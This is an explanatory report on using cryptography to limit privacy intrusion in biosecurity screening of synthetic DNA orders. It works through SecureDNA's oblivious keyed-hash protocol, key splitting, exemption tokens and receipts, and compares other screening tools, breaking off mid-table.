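# Cryptographic limits on AI-enabled monitoring for biological weapons risk

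## What would be monitored, and what does it mean to limit monitoring by cryptography?

Biological monitoring here means searching for early signs that someone is preparing a biological weapon. These signs could appear in orders for synthetic DNA, laboratory records, sewage, or what people ask a chatbot. Nearly all of this material comes from people doing nothing wrong, and much of it is private or commercially valuable, so a system that searches it for weapons could also be used to watch scientists, companies or whole populations. Cryptography, the study of techniques for encoding, protecting and authenticating data, could in principle allow the search to run without letting the searchers read the data.

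Agencies usually limit monitoring by rule. They collect readable data and then restrict what each analyst may look up. Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, notes that the US National Security Agency already does this to varying degrees, and that the protection lasts only as long as the agency restrains itself. Under a cryptographic limit, the searcher either holds the data in scrambled form, without the key to unscramble it, or never holds the data at all. The searcher can then read the data only by stealing a key, exploiting a flaw in the system or getting the consent of whoever controls the key.

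Garfinkel compares the idea to a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who searches a bag by hand sees everything in it, while an ideal dog reveals only whether the bag contains explosives. Garfinkel argues that software might do the same for data, because AI is taking over more of the judgements that human analysts now make. A human analyst has to read a file to judge it, but any judgement a computer can make on readable data it can in principle also make on encrypted data.

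### How custom DNA is ordered and made

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T, so a text file can describe any stretch of it. A laboratory that wants a particular stretch sends such a file to a DNA synthesis provider, a company that makes DNA to order, and the provider ships back the molecule. According to *Gene Synthesis Security*, a page by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, researchers around the world routinely place such orders every week, with dozens of providers.

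The provider doesn't need a natural sample to copy. It builds short strands base by base, then assembles them into longer double-stranded pieces, as GENEWIZ's *A Beginner's Guide to Artificial DNA Synthesis* (2025) explains. Each base is added in a separate chemical step to a strand held on a solid support, and according to Crosby, in *Unlocking synthetic biology through DNA synthesis*, the work becomes slower and more error-prone as the strand gets longer. This is partly why laboratories buy gene-length DNA from specialists. The price has nevertheless fallen from more than $10 per base pair in 2002, when researchers first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA, to less than a thousandth of that two decades later, according to Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

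A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so the user doesn't have to order it from a company. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, warned that such machines could disrupt both the centralized DNA market and the safety checks that go with it (NTI, 2023). Any check then has to happen in the machine itself.

### Why check the order, and what to check

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), makes the fullest case for monitoring DNA orders. IFP and its research partners assessed more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every route to engineering a pandemic-capable pathogen requires synthetic DNA. Only about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in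 the EU. An order also shows directly whether someone wants a piece of smallpox or the gene for a fluorescent protein, along with the buyer's name, whereas the sale of a pipette gives no hint of what the buyer intends.

The authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, so the ranking comes from people already committed to the approach. They acknowledge that there is no known case of synthetic DNA being used in a biological weapon. Their argument is about future risk, since synthesis keeps getting cheaper and AI is enabling more people to do sophisticated biological work.

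DNA providers can check what is ordered and who is ordering it. Sequence screening compares the ordered DNA with a hazard list, a database of dangerous sequences, and flags the order for attention if it resembles one of them. Customer screening checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use. The US health department's guidance to providers (HHS, 2023) aims to keep people without a legitimate and peaceful purpose from getting genetic material that could contribute to disease or toxicity. A companion guide from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, connects the two checks by having providers verify each recipient of a sequence of concern.

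Neither check is enough alone. IFP mentions that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a synthetic Ebola virus to test treatments faster. A sequence check should flag such an order, and a customer check should then clear it. The checks also differ in cost, since free software can screen sequences, while customer screening means going through publication records, institutional affiliations and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost of a customer check at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, against a typical gene order of $70 to $210.

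Checking a sequence also intrudes on research plans, while checking a person intrudes on their identity and history. Cryptography is well suited to comparing a sequence with a list, which is a calculation, but less suited to judging from documents whether a stranger's stated purpose is genuine.

Sources disagree about how much of the market already screens. NTI wrote in 2023 that nearly all synthetic DNA came from providers that did, but IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced adequate coverage. Governments are starting to require screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026 that makes both checks a condition of selling to federally funded life scientists. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

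### Why both sides want secrecy

A sequence can be the most valuable thing a biotechnology company owns. It may describe a drug candidate months before the company applies for a patent. A screening service that received every order in readable form would therefore hold the whole industry's research plans. Baum and colleagues note that some customers value benchtop synthesizers because the machines let them keep trade secrets in-house.

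The people who maintain the hazard list have their own reason for secrecy, because anyone who knows exactly what triggers a flag can try to avoid triggering it. Baum and colleagues add that putting a newly recognised threat on a public list advertises it as credible. But governments publish their lists of controlled pathogens, and the genomes of many of those pathogens are freely available, so for these pathogens a secret list hides little beyond the exact matching criteria. Secrecy therefore matters most for threats that only a few scientists have noticed.

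Someone has to check whether a customer's DNA order overlaps with a list of hazardous sequences, even though neither the customer nor the keeper of the list will show what they hold. SecureDNA, the free screening system that Baum and colleagues describe, is one attempt to do this.

### The cryptographic tools

Ordinary encryption depends on a key, which Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography* (2025) describes as, in general, a string of digits needed to both encrypt and decrypt a message.

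A hash is a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from a piece of data without using a key. The same data always give the same code, a slight change gives a very different one, and in practice nobody can work out the data from the code. A researcher can print the hash of an unpublished result in a newspaper, then release the result later to prove that it existed on the day the hash was printed. Two parties can also compare hashes to learn whether they hold the same item without showing it to each other.

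An ordinary hash does not hide an item when there are few possibilities. Anyone can hash all ten thousand four-digit PINs and see which one matches, and Baum and colleagues point out that short pieces of DNA have the same weakness. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test guesses. A hospital could replace patients' names with keyed hashes before lending records to researchers. The researchers could then follow one patient from visit to visit, but could not look up a neighbour by hashing the neighbour's name.

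Whoever holds the key can still test guesses at will. Secret sharing deals with this by splitting a secret, such as this key, into shares. An agreed number of shares can restore the secret, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it. For example, five siblings could each hold a share of the code to the family safe, with any three shares enough to open it.

Multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input private. Garfinkel's example is a dating app that announces a match only if both people express interest. The app's operator sees every answer, but Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that the two people could get the same result without an operator. In 2008, more than a thousand bidders in a Danish sugar beet auction used the technique to settle prices without disclosing their bids.

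Private set intersection is a narrower task in which two parties, each holding a list, learn which entries are on both lists and nothing about the rest. For example, two acquaintances could find the phone contacts they share without handing over their address books. Sequence screening is nearly the same task, with pieces of the ordered sequence as one list and the hazard list as the other.

Homomorphic encryption lets a single party do a whole computation on encrypted data that it cannot read. The answer is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can decrypt it. An online medical service could check a customer's genome for health risks without being able to read the genome or the results. Homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation. In 2021 Garfinkel judged that multiparty protocols require far less, though they need a great deal of communication between the parties. All three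 techniques (multiparty computation, private set intersection and homomorphic encryption) are forms of secure computation, which means computing on data without revealing it to those who do the computing.

A secure enclave serves the same purpose through hardware. It is a sealed area of a chip meant to hide data even from the machine's owner. Similarly, a phone can keep a fingerprint in a protected part of its processor, so that the rest of the phone receives only the result of a match. The user has to trust the chip's maker.

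A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Alice wants to show Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls without revealing the number. She puts a secret number of balls in a bucket and announces what the total will be after she empties one of the cups into it. Bob chooses which cup, then counts the balls in the bucket. If the cups differ, Alice gets caught half the time, so she would get through ten rounds, each with a new secret number, about once in a thousand attempts.

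Differential privacy adds a measured amount of randomness to statistics so that a reader can learn very little about any one person. For example, in an old survey method, each respondent to an embarrassing question tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully on heads and says yes on tails. If 60% say yes, the true figure is about 20%, but no one can tell whether any particular yes is true. Differential privacy suits totals and trends, such as counts from a public-health survey. It can't help pick out one dangerous order because it is designed to hide individual cases.

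### Structured transparency

None of these tools settles which facts a system ought to let out, or to whom. For that question Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, offer a general framework. Structured transparency means arranging information flows so that agreed facts come out and nothing else does, and a system has it to the extent that it keeps to standards, set beforehand, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. A secret ballot is an old example: the public learns the count and nobody learns how a neighbour voted. (The name came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who has a monitoring design of his own.)

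Trask and colleagues trace most failures to three problems. The copy problem is that nothing technical stops a person who receives information from using it or passing it on. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes tied to others. A driver's licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the holder's name and address, and a birth date cut out of the card would not be convincing on its own. A trusted overseer who handles the data can solve both problems, but this creates the recursive oversight problem, because the overseer now knows more than anybody else and someone has to watch the overseer. A later paper, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), adds the edit problem, where a recipient cannot tell whether the sender altered the information before sharing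 it.

The paper is fairly optimistic about bundling and oversight. A zero-knowledge proof can establish a person's age and nothing more, and an auditor can run tests on encrypted records without reading them. But the paper says copying "can never truly be solved", and arguably should not be. Law and social sanctions have to provide much of the protection against it. For DNA screening, this means cryptography has to limit who gets a readable copy of a flagged customer's name and sequence, because it cannot take that information back once an investigator has it.

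The framework has five components, each illustrated with the analogy of a letter. Input privacy is the envelope, which lets the postal service carry the letter without reading it. Output privacy means leaving out anything from which the recipient could deduce what the writer wants to keep back. Input verification is the signature, which shows where the contents came from. Output verification is the wax seal, which shows that nobody tampered with the letter on the way. Flow governance concerns who has authority to change the arrangement, and its analogy is a safe with a combination lock that only the recipient can open.

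### One harmless order

Suppose a graduate student orders the gene for a fluorescent protein, a common laboratory marker, from a provider that uses an outside screening service.

Input privacy means that the screening service can check the gene without reading it. The provider still has to read the sequence to make it, so the student's sequence stays secret from the screening service and eavesdroppers but not from the provider. Only a benchtop synthesizer could keep the sequence inside the laboratory.

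Output privacy means that the answer, in this case "no match", should not let the service work out the gene or let the provider work out what is on the hazard list. A single "no match" reveals almost nothing, but a very large number of answers could together start to reveal the list, so Baum and colleagues limit the number and rate of queries.

Input verification checks that the sequence sent to the service is the one the provider is about to make, and that entries on the hazard list come from people entitled to add them. If the order had been flagged, the student might also need to prove that they belong to an approved laboratory, ideally without handing over a full personal file.

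Output verification gives the provider evidence that the check took place and used a current list. In Baum and colleagues' design, the provider receives a signed, time-stamped statement, which it can keep as a defence if someone later misuses its products.

The remaining issue is flow governance, which matters even for a harmless order. The system treats this order as harmless only because the gene is not on its list. Someone decides what goes on the list, how close a resemblance counts as a match, and who is told about it. If those people added a competitor's patented gene, or a gene from research that a government dislikes, the system would report orders for it just as reliably, and the cryptographic protection of the student's data would remain intact.

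### Three different promises

Descriptions of private monitoring often conflate three guarantees: that nobody reads the data, that the system reveals only agreed facts, and that nobody can change the agreed purpose. A system can provide any one of these without the others.

The promise that nobody reads the data is a promise of input privacy, which secure computation can largely provide. This protection always depends on conditions, for instance that fewer keyholders collude than are needed to rebuild the key, or that an enclave has no flaw. Input privacy also does not limit what the computation reveals in its result. A perfectly encrypted calculation could deliver the complete text of every order to an intelligence agency without anyone having read the data during the calculation.

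Whether a monitoring system reveals only the agreed facts depends on what it computes and how often it is wrong. In Garfinkel's sketch of a private mass-surveillance system, the agency receives only a list of suspicious people and needs a judge's approval to get more data on them. Each mistaken flag can therefore expose a harmless person to further inspection. This makes the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that a system flags, a measure of privacy as well as accuracy. At a rate of 0.1%, a system that screens a million harmless orders would flag a thousand of them.

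Fixing the purpose is the hardest of the three, because keyed hashes of a smallpox gene and a patented maize gene are both meaningless strings, and the mathematics cannot distinguish a legitimate entry from an abusive one. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and describe a company that analyses people's online activity under flawless encryption, then uses the results to manipulate them. Garfinkel observes that privacy-preserving surveillance helps enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones. Cryptography can, however, spread the power to change the hazard list. If a new entry needs approval from any three of five independent bodies, one corrupt official cannot widen the search alone, but three bodies acting together still can, as can a government with legal authority over three of them.

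## How can a DNA order be checked without anyone else reading it?

SecureDNA lets a DNA synthesis provider check an order against a hazard list that the provider can't read, using computers whose operators can't read the order.

Biologists and cryptographers set out the method in a 2020 preprint, *Cryptographic Aspects of DNA Screening*. They included Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT; Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption; and Andrew Yao, whose 1982 result underlies multiparty computation. According to SecureDNA's *Manuscripts* page, the protocol aims to keep the hazard list as secret as possible while leaving it usable, and to protect the privacy of the queries. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) report in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* that the SecureDNA Foundation, a Swiss nonprofit, launched the system in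 late 2022. Their study is an outside review of how the system works in practice, based partly on its published source code.

### Why simpler methods fail

The most direct method is for the provider to send the text of the order to a screening service. Ordinary encryption would protect the text only in transit, because the service would have to decrypt it before comparing it with anything, and could then read it.

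Sending the hazard list to the provider puts the list at risk instead of the order. Hundreds of companies, and eventually every benchtop synthesizer, would hold a copy, so a single theft would expose it. Baum and colleagues compare this to office printers that refuse to copy banknotes. Extracting the banknote patterns from a printer would gain a thief little, and new currencies rarely appear, whereas a list of biological threats is worth stealing and needs regular updates.

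The two sides could hash the list and the order and compare the resulting codes instead, but short pieces of DNA can be guessed, like four-digit PINs. SecureDNA checks pieces as short as 30 base pairs. With four possible bases at each position, there are 4^30 possible pieces of that length, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A 60-bit key has the same number of possible values, while modern encryption keys have at least 128 bits.

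An attacker would seldom have to try all of them, because much of the DNA that people order resembles something in a public genome database. To learn whether a company was working on a certain coronavirus, someone at the screening service could hash every piece of the virus's published genome, about 30,000 pieces, and look for the same codes in the company's queries. Anyone who held the hashed hazard list could use the same method to learn which published genomes were on it.

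A keyed hash would stop outsiders from doing this, but somebody has to hold the key. If every provider holds it, anyone who gets a leaked copy can test guesses against the whole list and against other companies' queries. If only the screening service holds it, the provider has to send the service a readable order to be hashed, and the customer is no better off than with the first method.

### The oblivious keyed hash

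SecureDNA's answer is an oblivious pseudorandom function, a keyed scrambling of an input in which the key holder never sees the input and the user never sees the key. The version it uses goes back to a 1999 paper by the cryptographers Moni Naor, Benny Pinkas and Omer Reingold. The function is

f_k(s) = M(s)^k

where s is a short piece of the ordered DNA, k is the secret key, and M is a public hash function. M turns the piece of DNA into a member of a mathematical group, which here means a set of numbers in which multiplying any two members always gives another member. Raising M(s) to the power k is quick. In a large and well-chosen group, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work backwards from M(s) and M(s)^k to k.

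The provider obtains M(s)^k in three steps:

1. It picks a random number b, called the blinding value, and sends M(s)^b to a keyserver, a computer that holds the key or part of it.
2. The keyserver raises what it receives to the power k and returns M(s)^(bk).
3. The provider removes the blinding by raising this to the power 1/b, which leaves M(s)^k.

The third step works because the two exponents can be applied in either order. The provider then sends M(s)^k to a separate database, which holds M(h)^k for every hazardous piece h. If s is one of those pieces, M(s)^k matches a stored value. Otherwise, it looks like a random number to the database's operator.

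The formal proof of secrecy relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that someone who has a group member g and the powers g^a and g^b cannot tell g^(ab) from a randomly chosen member of the group.

### A worked example

The same steps work with numbers small enough to check by hand. Multiplication here is modulo 23, so each product is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 then run 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and start again. These eleven numbers form a group. Since the powers repeat every eleven steps, arithmetic on the exponents is modulo 11.

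Suppose the piece of DNA hashes to M(s) = 4, the secret key is 3, and the provider picks 5 as its blinding value.

1. The provider computes 4^5 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12, and sends 12 to the keyserver.
2. The keyserver computes 12^3 = 1,728, which leaves 3, and returns 3.
3. The provider needs the exponent that undoes 5. This is 9, because 5 × 9 = 45, which is 1 modulo 11. It computes 3^9 = 19,683, which leaves 18.

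Direct calculation gives the same answer, since 4^3 = 64, which also leaves a remainder of 18. The provider now has the keyed hash of its piece of DNA without ever having the key.

The keyserver received only the number 12. If the piece had hashed to 2 instead of 4, a blinding value of 10 would also have produced 12. Exactly one blinding value turns each member of the group, except 1, into 12. The provider picks the value at random and uses a new one for every piece, so 12 was equally likely whatever the DNA was. More computing power would not help the keyserver's operator, because the number contains no information about the order.

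The key has weaker protection. The provider ends up with both 4 and 18, and with only eleven possible exponents, it could find the key by trying them all. SecureDNA's real group consists of points on an elliptic curve and has about 2^252 members, which is too many for trial and error. A sufficiently large quantum computer could still recover the key from such a pair, and Sherman and colleagues note that the function isn't secure against one. The SecureDNA team told them it doubted that any quantum-resistant replacement would be fast and compact enough.

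### Splitting the key

With a single keyserver, one break-in could expose the whole key. SecureDNA therefore divides the key among several keyservers, using a secret-sharing scheme that Adi Shamir, another of the system's designers, published in 1979.

In the simplest case, the key is the value of a straight line at x = 0. For example, the line 3 + 2x, with arithmetic modulo 11, gives the key 3. The first keyserver's share is the line's value at x = 1, which is 5, and the second's is its value at x = 2, which is 7. Two points determine a line, so anyone with both shares can compute the key by doubling the first and subtracting the second, which gives 10 − 7 = 3. One share alone is not enough to learn anything about the key, because a line through that point can have any value at x = 0.

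The keyservers can answer a query without bringing their shares together. The provider sends the same blinded number, 12, to both. The first computes 12^5, which is 18 modulo 23, and the second computes 12^7, which is 16. The provider then combines the answers using the formula for the line, "twice the first share minus the second". Because the shares are exponents, this means squaring the first answer and dividing by the second, or 18^2 / 16. The square of 18 is 324, which is 2 modulo 23. Dividing by 16 modulo 23 means multiplying by 13, because 16 × 13 = 208, which is 1 modulo 23. The result is 2 × 13 = 26, which is 3 modulo 23.

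This is the value the single keyserver returned earlier, and the provider unblinds it to 18 as before. In the deployed protocol, each keyserver does its part of this weighting before it replies, so the provider only has to multiply the answers together. Real systems can also use a curve of higher degree than a straight line, so that answering a query takes three or more shares.

A thief might break into the keyservers one at a time until they had enough shares. Rotating the shares defends against this. The keyservers switch to a new line with the same value at x = 0, for example 3 + 6x, which makes their shares 9 and 4 modulo 11. The key is still 3, because 2 × 9 − 4 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, so the hashed hazard list doesn't have to change. But a thief who stole the first keyserver's old share, 5, and later the second one's new share, 4, would calculate 2 × 5 − 4 = 6, the wrong key.

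Version 1.0.8 of SecureDNA, which Sherman and colleagues reviewed, did not include share rotation. SecureDNA's team said it could instead quickly pick an entirely new key and rebuild the hashed list. This also makes old shares useless. Contrary to the design, the same version generated the key in one place before splitting it, so a break-in at that moment could have exposed the whole key. The team said a future update would fix this.

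### Catching a wrong answer

Splitting the key also means that one keyserver can spoil the check by returning a wrong number, whether through a fault or an insider's tampering. The provider then ends up with a meaningless keyed hash that matches nothing in the database, and a dangerous order could go through as harmless.

Each keyserver could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its answer was correct, but this takes considerably more computing. *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that needs less computing, and SecureDNA has deployed it. The provider adds one extra query to each batch, chosen so that the provider knows in advance the product of all the correct answers.

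In the example, suppose the system publishes 2 and 2^3 = 8, which is 2 raised to the secret key. The provider raises both to a random power, say 5, and gets 9 and 16. It then knows that 9 raised to the secret key is 16, without knowing the key. It divides 9 by the hash of its DNA, 4, which gives 8 modulo 23. This result is the extra query. The provider blinds it and the hash separately and sends both.

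The correct unblinded answers are 6 and 18. Their product is 108, which leaves the expected remainder of 16 when divided by 23. If a faulty keyserver had turned the 18 into 13, the remainder would have been 9, and the provider would have detected the error. It could then check each keyserver's answers separately, drop the faulty one and repeat the query with others. Because every number has its own random blinding, a dishonest keyserver can't tell how to make two errors cancel out.

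One extra query is enough to check a batch of any size. In the authors' tests with five keyservers and almost no network delay, a batch of 5,000 queries took 337 milliseconds without the check and 339 with it. The proof that keyservers can't cheat relies on a new mathematical assumption, which the authors support with evidence but do not prove. A second version that doesn't need this assumption took 348 milliseconds. Both versions assume that fewer than half of the keyservers are dishonest.

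### Who learns what

If the graduate student's fluorescent protein gene is 720 bases long, the order contains 691 overlapping pieces of 30 bases, and each piece needs its own keyed hash. The table shows what each party learns when the system screens such an order, based on Baum and colleagues and Sherman and colleagues.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Whether the order is refused and, for well-known hazards, which part matched, the organism it came from and why that organism is dangerous | The key and the rest of the hazard list |
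| Provider | The full order, the customer's identity, the keyed hashes and the same details of any match | The key and the rest of the hazard list |
| Keyserver operators | Which provider's account sent the query, when, and how many pieces it contained, which shows roughly how long the order is | The DNA sequence, the finished keyed hashes and whether anything matched |
| Database operator | The provider's account, the time, the number of pieces, their keyed hashes and which of them match | The sequence of any piece that doesn't match |

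To protect the hazard list, the keyservers and the database limit how many queries each account can make. Both count the pieces an account has submitted in the past 24 hours and compare the total with that account's limit. The operators therefore learn the approximate size of every order, which slightly reduces the customer's privacy.

The database's operator can also tell when two orders share a piece of DNA, because the same piece always produces the same keyed hash while the key stays the same. To identify the piece, the operator would have to guess its sequence and get the keyservers to hash the guess. The limits on queries restrict this guessing too, unless the operator also controls enough keyservers to use the key freely.

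Sherman and colleagues tested whether orders stay secret, using a program that searches every essentially different way a protocol can run, including runs in which an attacker controls the network. They found no run in which the sequence leaked, and concluded that the secrecy of orders "appears solidly protected". Orders would stay secret even if TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, failed. The system's other security goals do depend on TLS, and they also found weaknesses in how its computers identify one another.

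The SecureDNA team cares more about hiding orders than about hiding the list. It told the reviewers that the list's secrecy matters mainly for the few newly discovered hazards. The reviewers had the impression that the team prioritized hiding orders because it was extremely concerned about adoption. They replied that a much simpler design would do if the list didn't need to be secret.

### Exemption tokens

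SecureDNA has exemption tokens for laboratories with good reasons to order dangerous sequences, such as the one that built the synthetic Ebola virus. A token is a digitally signed file that lists the sequences the laboratory may order. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check.

A biosafety officer, the person responsible for safe handling of biological material at an institution, issues the token. The officer's authority comes through a chain of certificates that starts with the SecureDNA Foundation. The token also names a physical device, such as a small security key, that generates one-time passcodes, so a thief who copied the token could not use it without the device.

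To place an order, the laboratory sends the provider its sequence, the token and a fresh passcode. The provider obtains keyed hashes for the ordered sequence as before, and then for the sequences listed in the token. It sends both sets to the database along with the token and the passcode. The database checks the passcode with an authentication service, looks for matches with the hazard list, and reports whether the token covers each match. The system also emails the biosafety officer every time someone uses the token, so the officer can notice an order that nobody in the laboratory placed.

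A token holder can issue narrower tokens, which can never cover anything the original did not. For example, the head of a laboratory with permission to order twenty viral genes could give a student a token for just one of them.

Authorised laboratories give up some privacy in return. Sherman and colleagues write that the token contains the list of permitted sequences and that the provider passes the whole token to the database. The database's operator can therefore find out which dangerous sequences a laboratory is permitted to order, whereas an ordinary customer's harmless order stays unreadable.

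Cryptography can show that the right officer signed a token and that nobody has altered it since, but the officer still has to judge the laboratory's work.

### Proof that screening took place

The signed receipts that Baum and colleagues proposed are now an optional feature of the software. Version 1.1.0 added a mode called verifiable screening, in which the provider sends the database a hash of its query. The database returns a signature covering that hash, its own answer and some details about the screening. The provider keeps the signature as its receipt.

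If a dispute arises later, the provider can show an investigator the query and the receipt. The investigator hashes the query again and checks that the result is the one the database signed. Changing even one base of the order would give a different hash, so a provider can't pass off the receipt for a harmless gene as the receipt for a dangerous one. The provider can't forge a "no match" either, because the signature also covers the database's answer.

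The receipt proves that the database returned a particular answer to a particular query, but it can't prove that the provider then made the DNA described in that query, or that it refused an order after the database reported a match.

### Results, speed and cost

Baum and colleagues tested their own system, SecureDNA, on 67 million base pairs of DNA from providers in the United States, Europe and China, comprising more than 150,000 genes and short sequences. According to a figure caption in the 2024 version of their paper, the system flagged 0.91% and denied 0.41%, but according to the main text, 0.86% matched the hazard list. By either account, the system flagged less than 1%.

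The paper reports no random false alarms, in which the system flags harmless DNA that happens to resemble a hazard. Finding none among 150,000 sequences suggests a true rate below about 1 in 50,000, assuming that future orders look like those in the test. This is impressive because random matches account for much of the cost of screening, as a trained person has to work out that each order is harmless.

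But a sequence can match the list for a good biological reason and still be for a scientist with a legitimate use. Almost all the customers in the test probably had legitimate uses. If so, the system flagged nearly 1% of legitimate sequences and refused about one in 240, and an exemption token or a person would have to resolve each refusal.

The test also can't measure how many dangerous orders the system would miss, because ordinary customers submit few or none. Measuring that requires a test set with known hazards. NIST, the US standards agency, started monthly tests of this kind in August 2025. SecureDNA is one of three partners that make the test material available to providers. Each set has 1,000 sequences: 200 that a provider should flag, 200 that it should let through, and 600 that don't count towards the score. NIST receives anonymised results, so they measure the state of screening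 among the providers who take part.

The cryptography adds little delay. In tests of the keyserver protocol, 5,000 queries to five keyservers took about a third of a second, or half a second over a simulated slow network connection. With twenty keyservers and no simulated slowdown, they took 0.57 seconds. Each machine used only one processor core. At one query per base pair, all 67 million base pairs would take about an hour and a quarter at the fastest of these rates, not counting the time needed to search the database.

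The system is free for providers, according to a list of screening tools kept by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The foundation runs the service as a nonprofit, so it and its funders pay for the servers. A provider still has to connect the software to its ordering system and deal with customers whose orders it refuses.

### The honest provider

The protocol assumes that the provider is "semi-honest", meaning that it follows the steps correctly but may try to learn what it can from the numbers it receives. A provider that wanted to make a dangerous sequence could skip the screening or ignore the result. Sherman and colleagues list this as an inherent limitation of the system, and no change to the keyed hash could remove it, because the provider controls the machine that makes the DNA.

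The assumption is reasonable for an established company that has a reputation to protect, doesn't want to sell a pathogen to a stranger, and mainly needs help recognising dangerous orders. It is less reasonable for a benchtop synthesizer, whose owner may be both customer and provider. The manufacturer would then have to build the machine so that it can't run without a result from the screening system, and so that the owner can't easily override this.

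SecureDNA also does nothing about providers that don't screen at all. Public figures on uptake mostly cover screening in general, so they don't show how much of the market uses SecureDNA. RAND's *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* cites a global map of more than 700 known providers, only a small fraction of which can be publicly identified as screening. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, and the map doesn't weight companies by how much DNA they sell, so the share of DNA that goes unscreened could be much smaller than the share of companies. RAND attributes the gap, particularly in poorer countries, more to governments not yet having taken up the issue than to active opposition. A free system removes one obstacle for these providers, but they still have little reason to refuse a paying customer if the law doesn't require screening and their other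 customers don't expect it.

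## What do the other screening systems in use reveal, and to whom?

SecureDNA is one of seven entries in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Companies and Available Tools to Assist Providers and Manufacturers*, which is meant to cover every screening tool on the market. Only its description mentions cryptography. With the other six, a customer's privacy depends on whose computer checks the order and what that computer's owner has promised.

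### The consortium's protocol

The best-known screening rules come from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that five providers founded in 2009. Three years earlier, a Guardian reporter had ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a London flat. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) credits that episode with drawing attention to the problem.

Consortium members commit to a shared protocol, now in its third version. Each provider, or a contractor it hires, uses software to compare orders with the consortium's hazard list, and a person reviews each sequence it flags (Berman, 2026, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*). The list combines public genome records with several governments' control lists, which name the pathogens and toxins whose sale or export those governments restrict. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes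 the reviewers as bioinformatics experts within the company. If the sequence still looks hazardous after review, the provider checks that the customer belongs to a recognised laboratory and isn't on a sanctions list.

The consortium does not need to see any of these orders, and it would struggle to process them. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the consortium had no full-time employees and no funding to maintain its own hazard list.

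The provider, however, sees everything and keeps it. In their 2009 announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founders promised to store all screening, customer and order records for at least eight years, and reserved the right to notify the authorities about problematic orders. ASPR recommends keeping records for at least three years, or longer if this isn't too much of a burden. The graduate student's order for a fluorescent protein gene could therefore stay in a readable archive for most of a decade. A thief or an investigator with a court order could get the same records from the provider whichever screening tool it used, including SecureDNA.

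### The Common Mechanism

The Common Mechanism is free, open-source software that a provider runs on its own computers. A working group convened by NTI and the World Economic Forum proposed it in 2020. Since 2024 it has been housed at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva.

The software first compares an order with statistical profiles of genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. It then searches public databases of DNA and proteins for the closest match, and checks whether the organism with that match is on a control list. If the organism is a bacterium or another non-viral pathogen, a third step clears genes with a known harmless function, such as those that cells need to stay alive. The provider's own staff handle any flags and decide how far to investigate when the software can't determine whether a gene is dangerous.

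IBBIS doesn't receive the orders or the flags. Its screening code is public, so anyone can check that it sends nothing out, but a customer still has to trust that the provider is running the published version.

SeqScreen, from Rice University and the company Signature Science, can also run locally. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST installed it on site for a comparison of six screening tools.

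### The commercial tools

The same comparison covered three commercial products: Aclid, from a New York company of the same name; FAST-NA Scanner, from RTX BBN Technologies, part of the defence contractor RTX; and UltraSEQ, from Battelle, a research institute in Ohio. The Johns Hopkins list quotes the vendors' descriptions of these products without verifying them.

RTX BBN describes software that fits into a provider's existing workflow, so orders may stay with the provider, but the description doesn't confirm this. Battelle's description covers only detection. Aclid offers to follow up with customers, verify their credentials and bring all of a provider's biosecurity data together. If Aclid holds that data on its own computers, it could know who placed a flagged order as well as what was in it.

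None of the three descriptions mentions where the software processes an order, how long anyone keeps it, or whether the vendor's staff can read it. A provider would have to settle these points in its contract with the vendor, and the provider's customers may never see that contract.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that nearly all the companies that sell screening services are American, and they want the US government to help those companies export. Wheeler and colleagues point out that earlier US-funded tools had strong ties to defence and intelligence agencies, which made it hard for people in other countries to trust them fully. A synthesis provider in Shenzhen might reasonably hesitate to send its customers' research to a US contractor in readable form.

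### Three arrangements compared

The tools fit into three broad arrangements. According to Wheeler and colleagues, most makers of benchtop synthesizers expected to use the design in the middle column.

| | Software on the provider's computers | Remote service that reads the order | Remote service that can't read the order |
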